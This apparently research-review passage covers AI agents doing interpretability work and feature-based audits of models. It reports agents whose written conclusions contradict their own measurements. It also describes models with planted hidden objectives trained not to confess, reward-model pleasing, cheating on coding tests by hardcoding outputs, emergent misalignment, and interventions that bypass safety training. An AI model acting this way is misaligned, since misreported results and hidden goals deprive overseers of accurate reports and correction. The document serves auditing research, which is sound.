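The agents are more clearly at fault when they misread activations. In a Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a good test that used the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. Its feature activated more strongly on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8), but Claude submitted the feature anyway. GLM-5.2 tested its symptom feature on the medical history of a healthy accountant, got an activation of 70, and dismissed this as negligible in its report. Both agents misread experiments that refuted their hypotheses,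 so their written conclusions need checking against their measurements.

Three other agents, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not run the test they needed. They all submitted a feature for Portuguese that is inactive on a Portuguese sentence about children playing in the rain but active on an English sentence about a warranty. Sol had considered the same feature, found it inactive on a Portuguese request to book a restaurant table, and chose another. Claude Opus 5 also tested its first candidate for a cat feature. The activation was 33 on a sentence about a cat, but 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter", so Opus concluded that the feature responds to the letters "cat" and rejected it.

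Agents that searched more did not reliably score higher. Kimi K3 wrote 39 texts and tested 32 features per task on average, while the lower-scoring Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 and tested 67. Repeating the whole investigation could help more, because most agents chose the same feature in all three runs on only half of the tasks or fewer. Taking the best of the three runs on each task would raise Grok's Steering score from 31.5 to 46.0. Across the ten agents, this gain ranges from 4 to 15 points, while the best and worst agents' average Steering scores differ by only 11. An agent with a steering tool could pick the best run itself, but it would then have to be scored on prompts it had not used to make that choice.

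## Finding and explaining circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues had to find the 26 attention heads in their circuit among GPT-2 small's 144, then work out what each one did to produce "Mary". In 2023, researchers automated much of the search. Explaining what the parts of a circuit do is harder to automate, and agents have only recently begun to attempt it.

### ACDC's pruning loop

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated localisation with an algorithm called ACDC, which searches for connections between components rather than for individual components (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). Each component of GPT-2 small can read the output of every earlier component, so the model has about 32,000 possible connections.

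A person supplies prompts on which the model does the task, a corrupted version of each prompt on which the task is absent, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the whole model as the circuit.
2. Take one connection into the current component and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the circuit's predictions now are from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ.
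4. If the divergence rose by less than τ, cut the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming connections, then move to the next component back.

Conmy and colleagues tested their automated search method, ACDC, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

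When two connections carry the same information, cutting either one alone changes little, so ACDC cuts whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit can be faithful but incomplete, like one without its backup heads. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, the order of testing affected the result.

ACDC also tends to miss heads that lower the score of the right answer. In the Mary-and-John task, it missed them when its metric was the gap between the two names' scores. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds, which keep many more connections.

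### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections from two ordinary runs, one on the original prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, plus one backward pass to calculate gradients. If e is what a connection carries and L is the model's score on the task, then

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

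with the gradient taken at e_original. This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it assumes L keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the corrupted value.

Suppose that moving a fraction λ of the way from the original value to the corrupted one changes L by 2λ − λ². Full replacement (λ = 1) changes L by 1, but attribution patching estimates a change of 2 because the slope at λ = 0 is 2.

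Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found much the same error in practice. Their method ranks connections by estimated effect size and keeps the top k. On a task about completing Python documentation, the estimates agreed only weakly with real activation patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as the real effects. The method still recovered the human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. The results improved further when they ran ACDC on the connections kept by attribution patching.

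Oddly, a poor approximation of ACDC's own measurement comes closer to the human-found circuits than ACDC does. Syed and colleagues point out that those circuits are themselves imperfect, so a closer match may not mean a better circuit.

Later methods try to correct for the curve. EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the original and corrupted inputs, which the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as a way to make circuits more faithful. In the example, the slope at λ is 2 − 2λ, which averages to the correct answer of 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which would also give exactly 1 here because the curve is quadratic.

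### Faithfulness depends on the intervention

All these methods have to remove a connection or component, and researchers do this differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which on its own had reproduced 87% of the gap between the scores for the two names. Miller and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time:

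- Removing connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing activations with those from a single corrupted sentence, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores.
- Removing components at every token position, instead of sparing the positions named in the circuit, also gave lower scores.

Some combinations scored over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave "Mary" a larger lead over "John" than the full model does. Others could score below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked "John" above "Mary". The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with connections at specific token positions, had a median score well over 100%.

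A circuit's score depends even on whether the gaps are averaged before or after they are turned into percentages. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the gaps first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead, and they found sentences where the circuit's gap was hundreds of times the full model's. So the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

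The choice of intervention can also determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny model that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model was compiled from a program, so its workings are known exactly. One of its connections carries only token positions. These are the same in the corrupted prompt, so patching the connection changes nothing and ACDC cuts it. Setting the connection to zero instead removes the position information and breaks the model.

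Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, so they concluded that ACDC and two other algorithms had failed on the model. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that fits patching as the correct one, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

Both answers are valid because they address different questions, and an algorithm can't determine which one the researcher meant to ask. In the Mary-and-John task, she can ask how the model produces "Mary" given that a name comes next, or she can also ask how it determines that a name comes next. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences suits the first question because it preserves the information that a name comes next, while setting them to zero removes that information and so suits the second.

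### Localisation in 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) made methods easier to compare by fixing these choices. It supplies prompts and their corrupted versions for four tasks: the Mary and John task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. A private test set for the Mary and John task contains names that don't appear in the public data.

They also avoid judging a method by one circuit of an arbitrary size. Let m be the score gap between the original prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

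f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything removed. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections. One of their metrics, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve, so it rewards circuits that perform well. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and f = 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the model.

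The two metrics differ on heads that work against the right answer. If leaving these heads out raises f from 1 to 1.3, CPR improves and CMD gets worse. CMD is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants to explain everything the model does.

The two best-performing families of methods were attribution, which includes attribution patching, and mask optimisation, which uses gradient descent to learn which connections can be removed.

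Models trained to contain a known circuit allow a more direct test. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports results on 16 such models from a collection called InterpBench. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The median was 0.959 for ACDC, 0.910 for EAP-IG and 0.902 for a new method that learns from other circuits. ACDC, though slow, therefore scored highest when the correct circuit was known more reliably, at least on small models where its running time is manageable.

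Most methods start from scratch on each new task, so learning from other circuits could save a lot of repeated work. *MechRL* found that a single agent recovered faithful circuits for the twelve behaviours it was trained on and could also handle behaviours it had not seen.

Other researchers look for a separate circuit for each prompt, which avoids circuits that are right only on average. *Query Circuits* reports that circuits with 1.3% of a model's connections recover about 60% of its performance on a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Attribution graphs also cover one prompt each. Hanna and colleagues have tested their software for making these graphs on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

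Once a researcher has chosen the task, the corrupted prompts and the intervention, a program can usually produce a reasonable list of important connections. But she still doesn't know what the heads and layers they connect do.

### An agent against six published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the components of circuits that people had already explained, and compared the agent's explanations with the human ones.

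| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Greater than | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Llama 7B | 64 | 4 |

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one component at a time. It can look at what a head attends to, use activation patching, and apply the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of the model into scores for output words. In each round it reads its latest results, states three to five hypotheses, and chooses the next experiments, often with prompts it wrote itself. After the agent has described every component, Claude groups the components by their descriptions.

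Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot baseline. The baseline also used Claude Opus 4.1, but it received a fixed set of results from the same tools and had to write its description in one attempt.

GPT-5 matched each description to the published group it fitted best, and the score was the share of components matched to the right group. Two other measures compared the agent's groups and their descriptions with the published ones. The matching test is fairly lenient, especially for the greater-than circuit, which has only two groups to choose from.

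Over three runs on each circuit, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. The agent and the baseline both came fairly close to the published explanations but rarely matched them completely. Being free to choose its experiments gave the agent no clear or consistent advantage over the baseline on any of the three measures.

The agent may still have been doing better research. For example, it tested whether a head in the Mary-and-John circuit also works when the sentence is about a company and a client, which the one-shot system can't do. But the score measures only agreement with the published conclusion, so the result could mean either that the experiments didn't help or that the score was too crude to detect the benefit.

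#### Doubtful published labels

The published explanations can also be wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this behaviour. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 texts from the Pile and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

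An agent that describes this head accurately may get a lower score for disagreeing with the label. Haklay and colleagues found similar problems in the circuit for entity tracking, a task whose prompts list which box each object is in. Several of the heads that supposedly fetch the right object did not do so consistently.

#### Recall of the published answer

Claude may also have memorized the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run experiments, it named the types of attention head and gave their layers and numbers. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recall.

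This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, though one of the one-shot system's descriptions used the paper's term "name mover". Both systems still made mistakes about the circuit, even though Claude could list it from memory.

Guessing may be enough to explain less famous circuits. Claude could propose a plausible algorithm for entity tracking without seeing any results, because there are few ways to look up what is in a box.

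Haklay and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning by corrupting the experimental results. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed them with the originals:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Both systems got much worse when α rose above 0.7, so they must have been using the results. If Claude were only reciting the paper, the noise would have made little difference. The lack of much change at lower values is harder to interpret. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary" in every prompt, then at α = 0.7 about 0.27 would still be on "Mary" each time, while the shuffled 0.63 would usually land on a different word. Somebody reading ten such results could still spot the pattern. Claude may have done this, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

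### Swapping heads to test a grouping

Haklay and colleagues evaluate groups without a published answer by swapping the weights of two heads. If the heads do the same job, the model's predictions should hardly change.

For each pair of heads, they swap the weights that decide where the heads attend, and separately the weights that decide what the heads write. They measure how much each swap changes the model's predictions on 40 examples, and take the average as the distance between the two heads. They use these distances to calculate the silhouette score of each grouping.

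| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The automatic groups were clearly better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. The gap was largest for entity tracking, which has the most heads. The agent's best run there scored only −0.09. Again, the agent had no consistent advantage over the one-shot system.

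Results varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, both systems' best runs scored 0.30, almost twice the experts' score. A researcher could therefore run the agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping, without needing a published answer. In four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the experts' groupings, but in the fifth, Pythia, the correlation was close to zero.

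The test does not measure whether the descriptions are right. If an agent correctly groups the three name movers but describes them as heads that detect verbs, it will get the same silhouette score as if it had described them correctly. The experts' score of 0.02 for coloured objects is also puzzling, since it suggests either that their groups don't reflect what the heads do or that swapping weights fails to detect it.

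### HyVE and circuits with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid most of the problems with published explanations by using circuits whose functions they can look up. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits from InterpBench, with 163 components in total. Each circuit comes from a small model trained to carry out a short program, such as one for counting or sorting, and each component corresponds to a variable in that program. They left out the two versions of the Mary-and-John task because an agent might remember the answer.

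Their agent, HyVE, gets a circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. For each component, it does the following:

1. Observe: plan and write code to inspect the component's activations or attention.
2. Hypothesise: state what the component does.
3. Validate: plan an intervention that could refute the hypothesis, write the code and run it.
4. If the result refutes the hypothesis, form a new one, up to three in all.

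At the end, HyVE gives each component one of five role tags, such as "aggregator", and describes both the component and the task the whole circuit performs. It receives the list of tags only at this point, so the tags can't influence its hypotheses. Two language models score the descriptions of components and tasks, and the lower score counts.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
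|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The 79% for tags is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that always chose "mapper" would score 44% (it is the right tag for 72 of the 163 components). The descriptions are closer to what a researcher needs, and the best score for those was only 0.59, on a scale where a partly correct description gets 0.5.

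An agent can describe a circuit's task correctly without understanding the circuit, since it may be able to guess the task from the five examples. Khan and colleagues saw this when they gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same Claude model (76.7%), but did worse on the individual components. It used a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it never loaded the model containing the circuit.

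#### Failures in validation

The agents were good at forming hypotheses that fitted their observations. On a sample of 17 components, people rated this fit at an average of 1.94 out of 2 for hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. The agents' problems usually arose when they tried to test the hypotheses.

Sometimes the plan didn't test the agent's hypothesis. For a circuit that marks words associated with spam, an agent hypothesized that an MLP layer gathers information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the layer at the positions of spam words and disable one neuron, then see if performance fell. A drop would show that the layer matters, but not that it gathers information from earlier tokens. An MLP layer can't do that itself, because it processes each position separately.

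In other cases the plan was good but the code failed. GPT-5.4 wrote the strongest plans, but almost half of its code runs ended in an error. The agents mixed up array dimensions, misused library functions and did not account for the marker at the start of the text. Claude wrote reliable code but weaker plans.

If HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to the people who review the results. Otherwise a reader could easily mistake an untested guess for a finding.

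Without validation, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude, but by only three points for GPT-5.4 and one for Qwen.

#### Addition in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a model that nobody had built around a known program. The circuit has ten components and helps Llama-3-8B add three numbers. Some of the components look important through the logit lens but have little effect when somebody intervenes on them. Khan and colleagues worked out the reference answers with their own interventions, and three people rated HyVE's descriptions:

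| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, but on this language model circuit it got seven of ten wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the answer was visible in the component's activations. One circuit is not enough to rank the models, but the result suggests that success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to language models, where there is more misleading evidence.

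Claude's eight correct descriptions are encouraging. They are unlikely to come from memory, because the study that found this circuit appeared after the models' reported training cutoff.

### Questions about an attribution graph

Many people who study a model want to answer a particular question, such as whether it bases a prediction on an irrelevant clue, and don't need a description of every component. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a multi-agent system for such questions. A person asks a question in ordinary language, and the agents follow connections between features in an attribution graph until they can answer it. The system needs no additional training. For each kind of question, it has written instructions and suitable tools, such as one for steering features.

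Tan, Kabir and colleagues tested it in three ways:

- Find irrelevant features that influence a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations.
- Uncover something that a model knows but has been fine-tuned to keep secret.
- Choose interventions on features that get a model past its safety training.

On all three, Circuit Oracle did about as well as, or better than, task-specific methods that did not use the graph.

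Tests like these are easier to score than comparisons between explanations, because a program can check whether the agents named the secret without judging whether two descriptions mean the same thing. But a correct answer doesn't show that the agents understood the circuit. They might recognise the secret from the description of a single feature and be wrong about how the model hides it. Methods without a graph sometimes do comparably well, so following the connections may not always be necessary to find the secret.

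### Testing explanations as the bottleneck

Testing whether an explanation is true is now the step that limits circuit work. The clearest evidence comes from InterpBench, because researchers have used its models to evaluate both finding circuits and explaining them. Localisation methods rank the right connections above the wrong ones more than 90% of the time, while the best agent's component descriptions average little better than "partly correct". These scores aren't on the same scale, and the localisation result covers only 16 models, but the difference fits what Khan and colleagues found about where HyVE fails. In these failures, the agents' first guesses usually follow from the evidence, but the experiment doesn't test the guess or doesn't run.

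Work on attribution graphs has a similar gap. Researchers often don't check automatic labels with a causal intervention, as Birardi and Paulo note in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*.

Some of these problems should lessen soon. Simpler tools could prevent many of HyVE's coding errors, and models newer than those Khan and colleagues tested may make fewer of them. Poor tests and misread results could last longer, since even the more recent Claude Opus 5 misread its own experiment when searching for a Portuguese feature.

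Localisation in large models may also be less reliable than its scores suggest. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so researchers measure faithfulness instead, and the result depends on the intervention they choose. If an agent's explanation of such a circuit fails a test, the agent may have misunderstood the components, or the localisation program may have given it the wrong ones.

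## Searching many model outputs for unexpected behaviour

All the circuit studies above start from a behaviour somebody had already noticed, such as completing a sentence with "Mary". A developer about to release a model also wants to know whether it does anything nobody thought to test for. The evidence may be somewhere in a hundred thousand conversations, too many for anyone to read.

Features can help her choose what to read. The usual pipeline has seven steps:

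1. Collect outputs from one model, or from two models given the same prompts.
2. Record which features are active on each output.
3. Rank the features by how active they are, or by how much they differ between the two models.
4. Pull out the passages that most activate the top features.
5. Group features that seem to reflect the same behaviour.
6. State a hypothesis about what the model does.
7. Test the hypothesis on new outputs, or by steering the model.

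Comparing the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed is known as model diffing. The simplest score for a feature is

Δ = mean activation in the new model − mean activation in the old model

Ranking features by the difference in how often they are active favours common behaviours. Suppose a company updates its customer service model. A feature for apologies goes from being active in 12% of answers to 30%, and a feature for promising refunds goes from 0.1% to 0.9%. Apologies rank far higher by difference (18 percentage points against 0.8), but refunds rank higher by ratio (9 against 2.5), and the company probably cares more about the refunds. However, ranking by ratio can also favour rare features that became more frequent by chance. With thousands of features, some will go from one answer in 10,000 to five, a fivefold rise, by luck.

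The features can come from the model under study or from a separate "reader" model that processes its text. A reader works on any model's outputs, including a competitor's, but it can detect only what shows in the text.

### Persona features

The best-known success used the model's activations. Betley and colleagues had discovered that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported the same effect with other kinds of bad data. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

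They looked for the cause in a dictionary of 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's middle layer, and narrowed it down in three stages:

- Ranking: they measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after the extra training, averaged the change over nine misaligned models, and kept about 1,000 features that rose the most.
- Steering: they amplified each of these in the original GPT-4o and had a model grade its answers. They kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Suppressing these ten in the misaligned models made the models behave better.
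- Reading: they interpreted the ten from top-activating examples, partly by hand and partly with descriptions from o3, another OpenAI model.

People had to interpret only one feature in about 200,000. They also chose the behaviour and the test prompts, and read a sample of high-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned.

The feature with the strongest effect is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features are active on sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

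The steering stage identified relevant features that did not stand out by rise in activation alone. The toxic persona feature ranked only tenth on that measure, and none of the nine above it made the final list. Three others on the list ranked 31st, 55th and 89th, and the remaining six ranked between 249th and 573rd. Someone who skipped the steering and read the top 100 features would have had to recognise four relevant ones among 96 others, and would have missed six.

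However, this method relied on knowing the problem in advance. The test prompts were chosen to elicit misalignment, and the grader was instructed to look for it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only the training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so someone inspecting all 100 could have found them. It is less clear how the steering stage would work for an unknown behaviour, since someone has to specify what the grader should count as bad.

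Once researchers know which feature to watch, it can give early warning of misalignment. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

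The researchers did not directly compare their method with reading the outputs, but reading would have suggested a similar explanation. When they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, to write insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". However, that was a different model and a different kind of training, and a model's reasoning won't always mention its persona so explicitly.

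A feature can also rise just because the new training data is about medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by comparing the misaligned model with one trained on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due to the field cancel out. The researchers take the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, then read their descriptions and select among them by hand.

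Another worry is that a feature found this way may describe the misaligned model without having caused its misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of random directions. If the persona directions have a larger effect, they are hard to dismiss as a by-product of the bad training.

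### Comparing what two models write

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* takes the other approach, with Llama 3.3 70B as the reader. For each of its roughly 65,000 features, Jiang, Sun and colleagues calculate the share of one model's answers on which the feature is active and subtract the same share for the other model. A language model relabels the top 200 features and summarises them as at most ten hypotheses. A language-model judge then checks each hypothesis against every answer. People choose the models and prompts, and the remaining steps can run without them.

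This method found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. When given a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking about a basket, Grok-4 explained the mismatch and answered several versions of the question. In a separate search of training data, Jiang and colleagues found that maths prompts in a particular format make the open model Tulu 3 add "I hope it is correct" to its answers.

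Jiang and colleagues compared their feature-based method with a language model that reads pairs of answers and lists the differences. The feature-based hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the language model cost two to eight times as much. Features were also more reliable for rare patterns. When the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, the features revealed these combinations, but the language model found them only in some orderings of the texts.

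Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model method and got a different result. They also objected to scoring hypotheses by the size of the difference alone. Let f be the share of answer pairs in which the judge sees the behaviour more in one answer than in the other, and p the share of those in which the hypothesis names the right model. The difference is then roughly

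f × (2p − 1)

A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A behaviour that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, also scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

Kempf and colleagues therefore measured f and p separately, on 500 prompts that neither method had used to form its hypotheses. Over three pairs of models, the two methods scored about the same on both measures, but differed more in the kind of hypothesis they produced. When they compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The hypothesis from the features was that it uses more "|" and "-" characters. Both are right, and a simple count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7%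 to 13.9%. Most people would find the first hypothesis more useful.

Another pair was a small Qwen model and a version of it trained on risky financial advice. Both methods found the harmful advice. That hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts. Only the language model detected that the trained version's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The features may have missed this because each one describes the text around a single token, which doesn't show how long the whole answer is.

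For the third pair, other researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method found this. A later check showed that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's activations might have revealed it.

### Changes during a training run

Features can also show how a model changes during training. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and form alliances that they often break. Two training runs produced 6,400 game records of about 50,000 tokens each.

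Meta-Autointerp uses a reader with 262,000 features. It calculates how closely each feature's activity in the player's own text follows the training step. A language model describes the features with the strongest trends, rates how much each would help someone understand the player's behaviour, and discards those with low ratings. It then groups the rest into "meta-features", which become the hypotheses.

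Grouping features helps because single features are often too narrow to mean much. In one game, four related features together showed that the model had started to play the role of Napoleon. Two of them, one for empires and one for royal titles, might on their own have just reflected the subject of the game.

For comparison, Yan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the games, first one at a time and then in batches, and had Claude Opus 4.5 form hypotheses from the summaries. Three experts rated the hypotheses without knowing where they came from. In a separate test, language models guessed which of two short passages came from early in training and which from late, with and without being shown the hypothesis.

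| Source of the hypotheses | Helpful, according to experts | Clear, according to experts | Significantly improved the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 |
| Meta-features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 |

Experts slightly preferred the hypotheses from summaries, but those hypotheses did worst in the guessing test. I would not conclude that they are worse, because the passages were only 250 tokens long and a hypothesis like "proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers" describes behaviour over a whole game.

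The test was also easy for hypotheses from features, because one passage in each pair came from text where the relevant feature was active. If the hypothesis is that imperial titles become more common and one passage contains "Your Majesty", the judge only has to spot it. Passing the test shows that the hypothesis describes something recognisable, but not that the behaviour became more common. In an additional check, the average gain in accuracy was about eight points for both summaries and features, so the counts in the table probably exaggerate the difference between them.

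Yan and colleagues then gave a similar test to 32 volunteers, who submitted 277 responses about 18 hypotheses. Some hypotheses helped a lot, such as the one that the model increasingly divides the map into "your area" and "my area", which raised people's accuracy by 52 points. But a hypothesis about switching to foreign languages, which had helped the language models by 34 points, made people 28 points less accurate, partly because several of the passages contained no foreign language. Only one of the hypotheses from summaries helped people. These figures are rough because there were only about 15 responses per hypothesis.

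The most interesting discovery required a person to read individual cases. The game gave the model a small reward for each message it sent, and one feature showed that the model had learned to send duplicates. While reading those cases, the researchers noticed that it had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which brought no reward. They confirmed this with a second feature and a keyword search. The researchers also worked out by manual inspection why one of the two training runs had failed. A single feature separated the runs at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged, and they found that it tracked correct use of the command for ending a phase of the game.

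Researchers can do a similar search before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) starts from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which developers use to teach a model how to respond. The researchers look for the concepts that best distinguish the two kinds of answer, using clusters of features so that one broad behaviour isn't split into many narrow ones. They predict that a model trained on the pairs will learn these concepts, then train one to check. This is a more direct test than asking a judge to order passages.

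### Finding a planted behaviour

Researchers can measure what a search misses by planting a behaviour and asking someone else to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders used in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams found the objective by inspecting active features, with sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques.

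People did the searching and interpreting in that exercise. They could also use methods that need no access to the model's internals, such as making the model write the user's side of a conversation, so we can't tell from their success how much the features helped. The same teams couldn't repeat the exercise without the features, because they already knew the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues solved this problem by replacing the teams with an agent, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained four versions of each, making 56 models, all trained not to confess. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. People designed the behaviours and tuned the tools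 on 12 of the models, but took no part in the investigations.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

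The feature tool gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. It ran the model on 50 general prompts, listed the most active features at each token, and had a language model remove positions where the features had no common theme. It did not compare the model with the original Llama, so it could not rank features by how much they had changed, as OpenAI had done successfully.

The features did help on one version of the model, where the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 using chat alone. They helped because they included AI governance and criticism of governments, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. But with each of two tools in the table, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

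In another case, a model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find the behaviour. A more capable agent might have used the clue.

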